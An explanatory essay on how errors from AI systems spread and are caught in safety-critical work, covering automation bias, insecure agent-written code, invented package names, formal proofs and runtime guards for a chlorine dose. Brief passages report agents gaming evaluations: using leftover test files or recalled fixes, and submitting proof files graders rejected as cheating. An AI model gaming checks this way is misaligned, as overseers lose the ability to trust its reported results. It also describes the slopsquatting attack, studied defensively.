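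Advocates of wide use can reply that nobody tests human experts to these rates either. A water company looks at an engineer's qualifications and experience before she writes her first procedure, but it does not ask her 30,000 questions. The examinations behind those qualifications are also unreliable. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on using models as examiners, cites a study of computing courses in which 28 graders with the same marking guide showed almost no agreement. It also cites a British clinical examination for doctors in which the strictness of the examiner changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25.

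The reply is correct about how employers come to trust people, but very low accident rates come from the reviews and protective devices around those people, and a model can work behind the same barriers. Suppose the owner wants no more than one harmful dose in a million changes to the chlorine setting. Showing by testing that whoever proposes the changes meets that rate would take three million trials. If a separate limit on the pump fails at most once in 1,000 demands, the proposer can make a harmful mistake no more than once in 1,000 changes, which takes 3,000 trials to show. The calculation holds only if the two fail independently, so the proposer must have no way to alter the limit.

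The reply therefore succeeds for finding documents, drafting, and writing code that engineers review and test. An owner can reasonably ask whether the work is at least as good after checking as it was before, without demanding an error rate that no engineer has ever demonstrated. The reply also succeeds for agents whose actions staff can easily undo, such as preparing a work order.

Comparing a model with people still takes a lot of data. Suppose engineers make a dangerous mistake in 2% of answers and the model in 1%. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about 2,300 answers from each. If the rates are one in 10,000 and one in 20,000, the experiment needs about 470,000 answers from each. Waymo could compare its injury rate with that of human drivers because its cars had driven hundreds of millions of miles. A single plant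 can make such comparisons only for fairly common mistakes, though many plants could pool their records.

Relying on the assistant for advice during an alarm is harder to justify, because the operator has little time to check its recommendations. In drafting, that check made a modest error rate acceptable. It is fair to judge the assistant by the same simulator exercises as operators, who can't rehearse every possible emergency either. But if the radiology results carry over, consistent answers are no reassurance, because the assistant may repeat a dangerous recommendation as consistently as a good one, though people can be confidently wrong too. Passing the exercises would justify using the assistant here only if they include unusual faults and measure how the operator and the assistant perform together, and if a protective device remains in place in case both are wrong.

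It fails when a model would control equipment with no backup protection, or would replace the protective device itself. The existing standard in those cases is a simple device, such as a fixed limit on a pump, rather than a person. Engineers can inspect and test that device and, for some designs, support it with a mathematical proof. A model that took over its job at SIL 3 would have to handle 30,000 demands without a failure, on inputs that resemble real emergencies, and the testing would normally have to start again after every update.

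## What happens to errors that users cannot check

Review catches a model's errors only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong answer. When users can't, an error may spread far beyond the conversation where it began.

### How an error becomes a fact

Suppose a new technician at the water plant asks the maintenance assistant for the pressure limit of dosing pump 3, and it answers "10 bar". The limit is 7 bar, but she has never worked on this pump, 10 sounds reasonable, and the manual is in another building. She types 10 bar into a draft of the maintenance procedure. The engineer who reviews the draft concentrates on the order of the steps, where he usually finds mistakes, and signs it.

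A month later, a contractor programming the high-pressure alarm takes the limit from the signed procedure and sets the alarm to sound at 9.5 bar. An inspector compares the alarm with the procedure and records that they agree. The plant has also added the procedure to the assistant's document store, so the next person who asks for the limit gets "10 bar" with a citation to an approved document. The guard that blocks any figure missing from the cited page lets this answer through, because the procedure contains the figure. The plant deletes conversations after 90 days, including the only record of where the number came from.

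Only the technician accepted an answer she couldn't judge. Everyone after her reasonably relied on a signed procedure, as people are supposed to do. An expert who doubts the figure now has to argue against a procedure, an alarm setting and an inspection record, all based on that one answer.

People spread errors this way long before language models. A model spreads them faster and can also take part in the later steps. For example, ASD's ACSC and its partners warn about agents that accept each other's hallucinations. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) adds that an agent's wrong judgement may become embedded in a chain of execution, evaluation and re-planning.

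Whether a second model would challenge the figure may depend on where the figure appears to come from. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), an AI agent stated a position, was shown a false finding, and had to revise or defend its view. How much the agent deferred varied with the supposed source of the finding, though the comparison was less clean than in the human study that inspired the experiment. In that study, people did worse with inaccurate advice whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human.

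### The arithmetic of a chain

A chain of steps follows the same arithmetic as the statements in a long safety document. If $n$ independent steps are each right with probability $p$, all of them are right with probability

$$P = p^n$$

If each of 100 steps is 99% reliable, the probability $P$ that all of them are correct is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. Shorter chains can also fail often if their steps are less reliable. EPRI's *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), a guide from a power-industry research institute, gives the example of software that fills in ten fields of a report, each with 95% accuracy. Only about 60% of the reports would have no errors.

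If a reviewer checks the work after each of the 100 steps and catches 80% of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of an error-free chain rises to about 82%.

The formula exaggerates the danger of errors that users soon notice. If a part number is wrong, the wrong gasket arrives and the technician sends it back. But the formula understates the danger of an error like the one about pump 3, because it treats the steps as independent, and everything calculated from the wrong limit is also wrong. Correcting such an error also requires finding every copy of it. If the figure has reached six documents and engineers have a 90% chance of finding it in each, they have only a 53% chance of finding all six.

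### The nuclear defect reports

Staff at a nuclear plant write a condition report whenever they notice something wrong. According to Reuters Events, the reports cover anything from broken office chairs to leaks and broken piping. Jensen Hughes' *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Manual Incident Report Review by 60%* puts the total for a single plant at 10,000 to 20,000 a year, and an engineer has to review each one for failures of high safety significance. Other staff decide how severe the problem is, which team should deal with it and how thoroughly to investigate.

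Nuclearn, the supplier with more than 65 American partners, sells software that makes some of these decisions. *Why We Invested in Nuclearn*, by its investor SJF Ventures, describes a case in which the software automated 87% of over 38,000 reports, saved more than 5,600 hours of engineering time and maintained 99.95% accuracy in "regulatory-critical decision support". That is about 33,000 reports, with ten minutes saved on each. The investor doesn't say who measured the accuracy, or against what. The 87% also seems higher than usual, since Nuclearn's *Backlogs are risk* assumes that about half of the reports can go through automatically.

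The software may not be a large language model in the sense used here. The EPRI guide, which Nuclearn wrote, describes classifiers that learn from a plant's past reports and choose from fixed lists of labels. Such a program can't invent a pressure limit, but it can put a report in the wrong category. The earlier formula for the residual errors in a draft works for both kinds of system, with the number of errors written as outputs ($N$) times error rate ($e$), and with $m$ for the share that reviewers miss:

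$$R = N \times e \times m$$

The table applies this to the 33,060 automated reports. The first error rate follows from the investor's accuracy figure. The other two are assumptions, as is the 80% detection rate, which is the share of errors that people catch in the reports they recheck.

| Error rate | Errors left if nobody rechecks | Errors left if staff recheck 10% of reports | Errors left if staff recheck every report |
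|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 17 | 15 | 3 |
| 1% | 331 | 304 | 66 |
| 5% | 1,653 | 1,521 | 331 |

Rechecking a tenth of the reports is meant to measure the error rate. It hardly reduces the number of errors, because nobody rechecks the other nine-tenths. EPRI recommends sending 5 to 10% of automated reports through the ordinary manual process, without telling the reviewers which ones they are.

People also make mistakes in this work, so these totals are not a reason to reject the software. EPRI estimates, from experience rather than a formal study, that manual decisions are wrong 1 to 2% of the time on highly important fields and more than 25% of the time on the codes that plants use to spot trends. At a 2% error rate, people would have made about 660 errors in the same 33,060 reports.

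The kind of error matters far more than the number of errors. EPRI's guide describes a typical severity split of 80% in the lowest category, 19% in the middle and 1% at the top. If that split applies, about 380 of the 38,000 reports were in the top category. A program that never put a report in the top category would be right about that category 99% of the time but would miss all 380.

The investor's figure leaves the same uncertainty. An accuracy of 99.95% means about 17 errors in the automated reports. These don't matter if they all sent reports of broken chairs to the wrong team, but if all 17 were top-category reports filed as minor, the software missed about one in 22 of the most serious problems. Blind sampling could easily miss all 17 errors, with a 42% chance of doing so in a 5% sample and a 17% chance in a 10% sample.

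EPRI anticipates part of this problem. It considers raw accuracy an unusable measure, expects plants to keep processing highly critical reports by hand, and suggests rules that send reports on certain subjects to people. It also recommends a separate check for reports unlike anything in the training data, because a classifier can be confidently wrong about those. These measures can still miss a serious problem described in ordinary words. If a worker writes "small drip under valve, wiped up", the classifier has thousands of harmless drips to compare it with, and nothing in the text indicates that this one comes from a cracked pipe in a safety system.

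In EPRI's method, the confidence the software needs before it acts also depends heavily on the severity of a possible error. The break-even confidence is the cost of an error divided by the sum of that cost and the value of a correct decision. In EPRI's example, a correct automated decision saves \$100 and a wrong one costs \$2,400, so the software should act when it is at least 96% confident. If the error could cost \$1 million, the threshold rises to 99.99%. A plant that uses one average cost for every report will set the threshold too low for the few that could lead to an accident. EPRI does advise plants to start well above the break-even point, partly because a model's stated confidence is often unreliable.

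Errors can also return through training. After a year of automation, the plant's archive contains thousands of decisions that the software made and nobody reviewed. If engineers retrain the software on that archive, it learns its own mistakes as correct answers and assigns them higher confidence. EPRI tells plants to mark automated records and leave them out of future training data.

### How many errors reviewers catch

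The table assumed that people catch 80% of the errors they look at. The true share varies widely, partly because of automation bias. This bias leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem the machine didn't flag. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies in aviation and task monitoring found both kinds long before modern AI.

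*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The suggestions were simulated, and results in ordinary practice may differ.

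*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect in an experiment where medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold only 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 overturned a correct judgement. Harmful switches therefore occurred in about 7% of assessments, and by this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

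Trials with language models show that people also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored a median of 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Perhaps the physicians who had the model rejected its good suggestions or didn't ask it the right questions. But in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. They still didn't reliably beat the AI alone.

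Average scores like these can hide automation bias, because good advice on most cases outweighs bad advice on a few. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised study in which physicians using a state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than decisions made without AI. It adds that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more to outputs that are harder to check.

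A model's style contributes to the problem. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) reports that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without making the answers more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence helped people judge more accurately whether the answers were correct. A technician would benefit from reading "probably 10 bar, but I found no manual for this variant", provided that the model's confidence was reliable.

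Some researchers find much less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find it used experts on tasks that matched their work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics. A program did little better than chance at identifying which notes came from doctors who had received the chatbot's help. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's text, but it doesn't show how they responded when the chatbot was wrong.

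The counter-evidence is a good reason not to apply results from bored online workers to engineers, but it doesn't account for the mammogram study, whose readers were professionals doing a familiar task. The ten correct suggestions at the start of that study may have mattered, because people have little reason to keep checking a tool that is usually right. An owner who needs a value for $m$ will have to measure it with the plant's own staff and documents, since the share of wrong pressure limits caught might range from nearly all for an engineer with the manual open to almost none for a new technician without it.

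### Programs that work but are not secure

Users can miss security flaws in code, even though code seems easier to check than prose because they can run it. Running a program shows whether it does what the user wanted, but most users never try what an attacker would try.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry and colleagues gave 47 people a set of security-related programming tasks and let some of them use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe that it was secure. People who trusted the assistant less and took more care over their requests wrote more secure code. That model is long obsolete, but the mismatch between confidence and security still matters because users now often leave the whole program to an agent.

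Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such agents in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* "Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and accepting the result with little review. The researchers found security flaws that the maintainers of open-source projects had repaired. For each one, they went back to the version before the repair, removed the flawed feature and asked an agent to write it again. One set of tests checked whether the feature worked, and another checked whether the flaw had returned. The resulting benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks, and a typical solution takes about 175 lines of code.

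SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working code of the agents tested, succeeding on 57% of the tasks. Only 11.8% of its solutions both worked and were secure, so 79.3% of the working ones had a security flaw. In one task, the agent had to write the function that checks a password on a website. Its version worked, but it returned an answer immediately when an account had no usable password. The secure version runs a dummy check in that case, so the answer takes the usual time. A user who logged in successfully wouldn't notice the flaw, but an attacker could measure the time difference and work out which usernames exist.

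Telling the agent which type of flaw to avoid raised the share of secure, working solutions only slightly, to 15.1%. When the agent had to identify the likely risks itself, that share was 14.5%, and the share of solutions that worked, secure or not, fell from 57% to 50%.

Every task in the benchmark comes from a place where a human programmer had already written a flaw, so the first human attempts would have scored zero for security. The figures therefore don't mean that four-fifths of all AI-written code is insecure, and they don't show whether agents are worse than people. They do show that agents make many of the same mistakes, and that the fact that code works is poor evidence that it is secure.

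Newer models write much more working code, but the security of that code has improved less. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* reports results for 21 combinations of agent and model, tested from February to May 2026 on a 200-task version of SusVibes. The coding tool Cursor produced working code on 84.9% of the tasks with both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. With GPT-5.5, 24.0% of the solutions were also secure, compared with 11.2% with Opus. A buyer who tested only whether the code worked would have seen no difference between the two models. Uvik's *AI coding agent security benchmark* reports a later high of 29.0% for secure solutions, from Cursor with Claude Fable 5.

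Because the repairs are public, some agents could score well without solving the problem. *Recall not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) found that agents had used files left in the test environment or recalled the published repairs. A large gap remained after Endor Labs corrected the scores. Endor Labs sells security tools for AI-written code, so it benefits from reporting poor results, but academic work on other languages also found poor results. In *SecureVibeBench* (2026), a set of 105 tasks in C and C++, the best agent produced correct and secure code 23.8% of the time.

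Results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Veracode, another security company, used its own 80 tasks for its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), and the best model passed 68% of the security tests. Veracode also reports that the average across more than 100 models has stayed at about 56% for four years. Either result is a good reason for a water plant to have a security specialist review any program that outsiders can reach, however well it runs.

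### Invented packages

Programmers usually download some of their code as ready-made packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. Normally this does little harm, because the download fails and the programmer notices. But anyone with an email address can register a new package, so an attacker can ask models for code, collect the package names they invent, and register harmful software under those names. The next programmer who follows the model's recommendation will install it. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this attack "slopsquatting", according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

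In *We have a package for you!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) checked 576,000 code samples from 16 models for packages that do not exist. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models were invented, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test on five newer models with nearly 200,000 samples. Their rates ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%, about the same as for the better models of 2024, and the one open-weight model was no longer much worse than the rest. All five invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' products. The models were not the strongest of 2026, and one ran with minimal reasoning to save money, so the best current systems may do better.

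The immediate danger is smaller than these rates suggest. Only about 1% of the invented names became real packages within six months. Churilov accidentally left a list of them public during that time, but the names on it were registered no faster than the others. Still, at least 23 names that the models suggested had previously hosted harmful software, which the registries had removed, and somebody published harmful software under another name after the experiment.

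Once an attacker registers an invented package name, a programmer who looks it up will find that the package exists, just as the guard at the water plant found "10 bar" in an approved procedure, but this doesn't show that the package is safe. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found that half of the packages its detector flagged as suspect were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. A better check covers who published the package, when they published it, and whether the project's own website links to it. A plant can avoid most of the risk by letting programmers install only packages from a reviewed list.

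Churilov's work also corrects an error well. Earlier versions reported 127 names common to all five models, a figure that was too high partly because it included valid code miscounted as invented packages. The November 2026 version replaces it with 104 and lists every number that changed, with the reason. Anyone who had quoted 127 can find out why it was wrong, but the contractor who copied "10 bar" has no such record.

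### Loss of skill

People may catch a smaller share of errors over the years if they stop practising. Engineers learn about a particular plant by writing its safety case (the argument from understanding, discussed earlier), but reviewers also need the more general ability to sense that an answer is wrong before they know why.

Automation can remove the work through which people acquire that skill. EPRI points out that software takes the easy condition reports first, leaving staff with the hard ones, which they process more slowly. A new reviewer would then start with difficult cases, without having sorted thousands of simple reports about leaks and broken chairs. The industry is already losing experience because a quarter of its workers are retiring, according to SJF Ventures.

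There is still little evidence that language models actually cause skill loss. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports fears that trainees will generate fewer ideas of their own and accept answers too early, but these fears come largely from opinion pieces and surveys. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a more specific finding that, in office work, fluent help made people feel they understood a subject well while they learned the least. If the same is true at the plant, a technician's own sense of competence is a poor guide to whether she could work without the assistant. The monthly day without it, suggested earlier, would be a better test.

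### What helps reviewers

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer has some of the best experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* calls this a "cognitive forcing function" and cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance. At the water plant, an engineer would write down his own estimate of a pump's limit before the software showed him the assistant's. This doesn't eliminate over-reliance. The experts in the tumour study made their own estimates first, and still abandoned 38 correct ones after seeing the AI's. It also takes time, so a plant would have to reserve it for figures where an error could hurt someone.

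Citations should help when checking them is easy. Explanations in general have a mixed record and can even make people trust wrong answers more. But according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, they reduce over-reliance when verifying an answer takes much less effort than working it out alone. A link that opens the pump's data plate at the right line makes verification that easy, but a link to a 300-page manual doesn't. The link also has to lead to the manufacturer's original, because a citation to the plant's own procedure would have repeated the error about pump 3.

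Independent recalculation goes further. A second engineer works out the figure from the original drawings without seeing the first result, and the two engineers then compare their answers. This would have stopped the pump 3 error at the first signature. The check loses much of its value if the second engineer asks the same assistant or another one, since different models often make the same mistakes. EPRI's blind sampling applies the same principle to a fraction of the reports. The trials described here tested neither practice, so the case for both rests on logic and long use in engineering.

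A plant can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by adding known errors to a draft. Suppose a supervisor adds 20 wrong figures, and the reviewers find 15 of them along with six genuine errors. If the genuine errors are as hard to spot as the added ones, the reviewers catch about 75%, so the draft originally had about eight genuine errors and about two remain. With only 20 added errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 53% to 89%. The supervisor also has to make the added errors realistic, include missing steps among them, and keep a list so that they can all be removed. The practice may also make reviewers more alert, but this is less certain.

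Limits on volume are easy to justify. Nuclearn assumes 40 condition reports a day and 15 minutes to screen each by hand, or ten hours of work. One reviewer with an eight-hour day must either leave eight reports unread or hurry through all of them. Hurrying may make mistakes worse, since time pressure seemed to make errors larger in the tumour study. A plant could therefore stop the assistant from producing new drafts whenever the queue exceeds what its reviewers can read at a normal pace. Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, also recommend training engineers and validating outputs, but say that these measures still need to be tested for effectiveness in real settings.

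Recording where each figure came from makes errors much easier to trace, though it won't make anyone better at spotting them. EPRI advises plants to store the model version, settings and input behind every automated decision. The procedure for pump 3 could have included a note that "10 bar" came from the assistant and that nobody had compared it with the manual. The contractor would then have had a reason to check the figure before setting the alarm, and once someone found the mistake, the plant could have searched for every other figure with the same note.

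## How much can be checked by machine

A simple program can check some outputs, so they don't need an expert reviewer. Suppose someone asks a model for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, and it answers 83 and 97. Finding them takes some searching, but a pocket calculator can confirm the answer in a second. The user only has to trust the calculator, so it doesn't matter how often the model hallucinates.

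Much harder work has the same property if a small trusted program can check the result. Checks vary greatly in what they guarantee. A formal proof is the strongest because it covers every possible case. Exact recalculation, simulation and software tests come next, roughly in that order, and a second model's approval guarantees nothing by itself.

### Checking a proof

In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about two quantities with almost identical formulas, the determinant and the permanent of a square table of numbers. If the table has $a$ and $b$ in its top row and $c$ and $d$ in its bottom row, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For a 13-by-13 table, each has more than six billion terms, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Mathematicians know efficient ways to compute the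 determinant. Valiant's conjecture implies that there are none for the permanent, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

Anthropic and OpenAI published separate AI-written proofs of the conjecture on November 23, 2026. Anthropic's paper is about 70 pages long, and a single false step could invalidate it. Both companies therefore also wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. Anthropic's Lean version is about 73,000 lines long, according to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that every step follows from basic logical axioms. It applies fixed rules, so fluent writing doesn't affect the result.

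The kernel is itself software, and Lean has had bugs. The usual remedy, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, is to run the proof through versions of the kernel written in other programming languages. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's proof.

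People still have to read the statement that the file proves. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted by NDTV, Lean checks the statements in the formal files, which may differ from those in the paper. If the files had accidentally defined a calculation as additions only, the theorem would have been easy to prove, and Lean's kernel would have accepted a correct proof of the wrong statement.

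The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude and published three days earlier, shows how experts deal with this. It has about 17 million lines, far too many to read, but its statement can be read. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library separately confirmed that the statement matches the accepted definition. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that dozens of people also built the proof on their own computers and got the same file. They ran the checkers on that exported file, so malicious code in the source could not affect the result.

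The label "machine-verified" means little until someone has checked the proof's assumptions by hand. Mintpath describes *p-neq-np-lean* as a machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP, while Arthanari (2026) claims the opposite in *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP*. They can't both be right, and the question remains open. Mintpath's proof relies on two added axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Its documentation calls them classical results, but a reader would have to check by hand that they are, and that the files state them correctly.

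### Software that comes with a proof

Programmers can use the same method to show that software works. They need a *specification*, an exact statement of what the program must do. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, give an example from a Python charting library that cut off the edges of some graphs. The repaired program has to find the smallest frame that holds every point. For the horizontal direction, the specification amounts to

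$$x_{\min} \le v_x \le x_{\max} \text{ for every point } v, \quad a_x = x_{\min} \text{ for some point } a, \quad b_x = x_{\max} \text{ for some point } b$$

The first condition requires every point to lie inside the frame, and the other two require each side to touch a point. Without those two, a program that always returned an enormous frame would satisfy the specification. Once a checker accepts a proof that the program meets all three conditions, the program is correct for every possible set of points, including sets nobody thought to test.

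Writing such proofs used to take so much labour that few programmers did it. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could write them instead. They gave models formal specifications, mostly for single functions, and asked for a program and its proof. If the checker rejected the result, the model received the error messages and tried again, usually up to five times. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in a language called Dafny, 44% in Verus (a version of Rust) and 27% in Lean. Unlike Lean, Dafny and Verus fill in much of the proof automatically, and the three sets of tasks also differed.

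Results improved quickly. By March 2026, GPT-5 had solved 64.6% of Verina, another set of Lean tasks, using the method in *WybeCoder* (2026). *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) cites a test called VeruSAGE, in which the best agent completed over 80% of 849 proofs taken from eight real Rust projects. The programs in that test already existed, so the agent only had to prove them correct.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task. Agents had to write 43 whole software projects and prove that the code met its specifications. The projects had 743 functions and 2,705 specifications in total. The strongest agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 27 of the projects. Claude Opus 4.8 finished eight. An unfinished project can still be dangerous, since a proof may be missing because the code is wrong.

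The agents had 90 minutes per project, and Opus was still writing proofs when its time ran out. NDTV reports that Claude, given 11 days, wrote a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Newer models with more time would probably finish many more of the Vero projects, so writing the proofs may soon be the easy part of such projects.

The agents also found ways to make proving easier. In five cases they replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. This was legitimate, since nobody had specified speed. But the graders rejected 14% of GPT-5.5's unproved specifications as cheating. They screen for tricks such as proving a theorem about one definition while the computer runs another. A plant that buys "verified" software needs the same checks, because a model that can't find a real proof may produce a file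 that only looks like one.

### Recalculation, simulation and tests

Exact recalculation is nearly as strong a check as proof, but it works for a narrower range of problems. An ordinary program takes the same inputs as the model and works out the answer from a fixed formula. For example, a flow of 500 cubic metres an hour at 2 grams of chlorine per cubic metre needs 1,000 grams an hour. If the assistant's draft gives 10,000, recalculating it in a spreadsheet will reveal the error. The check verifies the arithmetic but not the inputs, so if the flow figure comes from the wrong meter, both calculations can give the same wrong answer.

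For many plans, no formula can settle whether they are good. Engineers can run a new pump start-up sequence in a simulator and see whether the pressure stays below 7 bar. A good result applies only to the cases they ran, and only to the extent that the simulator behaves like the plant. If the simulator leaves out the shock wave that a fast-closing valve sends through a pipe, a sequence can look safe in every run and still exceed 7 bar in the plant. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the simulations and other experiments behind new cars as often massive but still incomplete.

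Software tests run the real program, so there is no doubt about a simulator, but they too cover only chosen cases. Ma and colleagues measured the effect of this limit by having Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair 500 real faults in Python software. 425 of its repairs passed every hidden test. An auditing model then wrote extra tests for those repairs, and a new test counted only if the programmers' original repair passed it and Claude's failed. The auditor found such a test for 134 of the 425 repairs, nearly a third. Some of the 134 may differ from the original repair only in harmless ways that the fault report never mentioned. Even so, passing the hidden tests was much weaker evidence of a correct repair than most users would assume.

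### Guards

Proofs, recalculation and tests can all happen before anyone uses the output. A guard, such as the one that blocks figures missing from the cited page, runs while the system is in use. Bloomfield and Rushby centre their approach on guards because they think nobody understands how AI works internally well enough to show directly that it is safe. They would shift as much trust as possible from the AI to simpler components around it, which engineers can analyse in the ordinary way.

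Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish guards by how the guards perceive the world. An unmanned aircraft might be safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can tell where the aircraft is, and a conventional guidance system can steer it back, so the guard needs no AI. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a system *assuredly guarded*. If engineers can show that the guard is almost certainly free of faults, they can make strong claims about the aircraft however badly its AI flies.

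A self-driving car is harder to guard. A rule against hitting pedestrians works only if the guard can recognise a pedestrian. That normally takes AI, which gives the guard the same weakness it was meant to cover. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and other, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same classifications would have failed to predict it too.

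Simple emergency braking avoids this problem, but it covers only some kinds of crash and creates new dangers if it reacts too readily. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that designers can sometimes change the job instead. For instance, an autonomous shuttle bus on its own closed track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians or other traffic. The water plant is easier to guard because a chlorine dose is a number, and a guard can compare numbers without any AI.

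A guard that blocks an action also needs a safe action to replace it. Simplex, an older design for control systems, pairs a complex controller, which runs the machine in normal conditions, with a simple backup that engineers fully understand. A switch monitors the machine and hands control to the backup when necessary.

The switch has to act while the simple controller can still recover. If a tank is filling at 2 centimetres a minute and the simple controller needs five minutes to stop the inflow, the switch must act while the tank still has at least 10 centimetres of room. A switch that acted only once the tank overflowed would detect the problem correctly, but too late to prevent it.

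### A guard for the chlorine dose

The limits proposed earlier for the water plant don't let the assistant set the chlorine dose. If an owner did allow it, a guard would sit between the assistant and the dosing controller, on a computer that the assistant's account can't change. Suppose the normal dose is 1.0 milligram per litre. With illustrative numbers, the guard accepts a requested dose $r$ only if

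$$0.5 \le r \le 2.0 \quad \text{and} \quad |r - d| \le 0.1 \text{ for every dose } d \text{ used in the past ten minutes}$$

The first condition is the permitted range and the second is the rate limit. Starting from a steady dose of 1.0, the guard would treat a series of requests like this:

| Time | Requested dose | Guard's response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 10 | Rejects | Far outside the range, perhaps a misplaced decimal point |
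| 9:05 | 1.1 | Accepts | Within the range and a small change |
| 9:06 | 1.2 | Rejects | The dose was still 1.0 less than ten minutes ago |

The rate limit has to apply to the total change in dose over a period of time. If the guard compared each request only with the current dose, the assistant could raise the dose from 1.0 to 2.0 in a second by sending ten small requests.

After a rejected request, the pump keeps the last accepted dose, and the guard sounds an alarm and records what happened. After three rejections in an hour, the guard locks the assistant out and a simple controller takes over, as in Simplex. That controller holds the dose at 1.0 by adjusting the pump to the flow of water, until an operator resets the system. The pump keeps running because stopping it would send untreated water to the town.

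The guard also limits slow errors. If the assistant, or an attacker controlling it, asked to raise the dose by 0.1 every ten minutes, the crew would have 90 minutes to notice before the dose reached the permitted maximum of 2.0. The dose would stop rising there even if nobody noticed.

The guard misses any wrong dose inside the allowed range. After a storm, dirty river water might need a dose of 1.5, but the guard would still let the assistant lower it gradually to 0.6. The guard also can't detect a faulty flow meter. If the meter shows half the true flow, each litre gets half the requested chlorine, even though the request looks normal. A separate chlorine sensor downstream would catch this, and the fixed limit on the pump still provides protection if the guard fails.

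The rules fit in a few dozen lines of code, so engineers could prove that no sequence of requests can take the accepted dose outside the range of 0.5 to 2.0. The proof would not show whether that range is right for this river.

### Specifications that miss the point

Models are much worse at writing specifications than at satisfying them. When Ma and colleagues gave Claude a correct specification for each of the 500 Python faults, the share of repairs that passed the hidden tests rose from 85% to about 95%. The share didn't improve when Claude had to write the specification itself. In a separate trial, only about 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit.

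Most of the bad descriptions were true but incomplete. Claude described one function correctly but left out others that the repair also had to change. At a water plant, a model might prove that the alarm for pump 3 sounds above 7 bar without covering the routine that silences alarms. The checker would accept the proof, but a fault in that routine could still cause an operator to miss a dangerous pressure.

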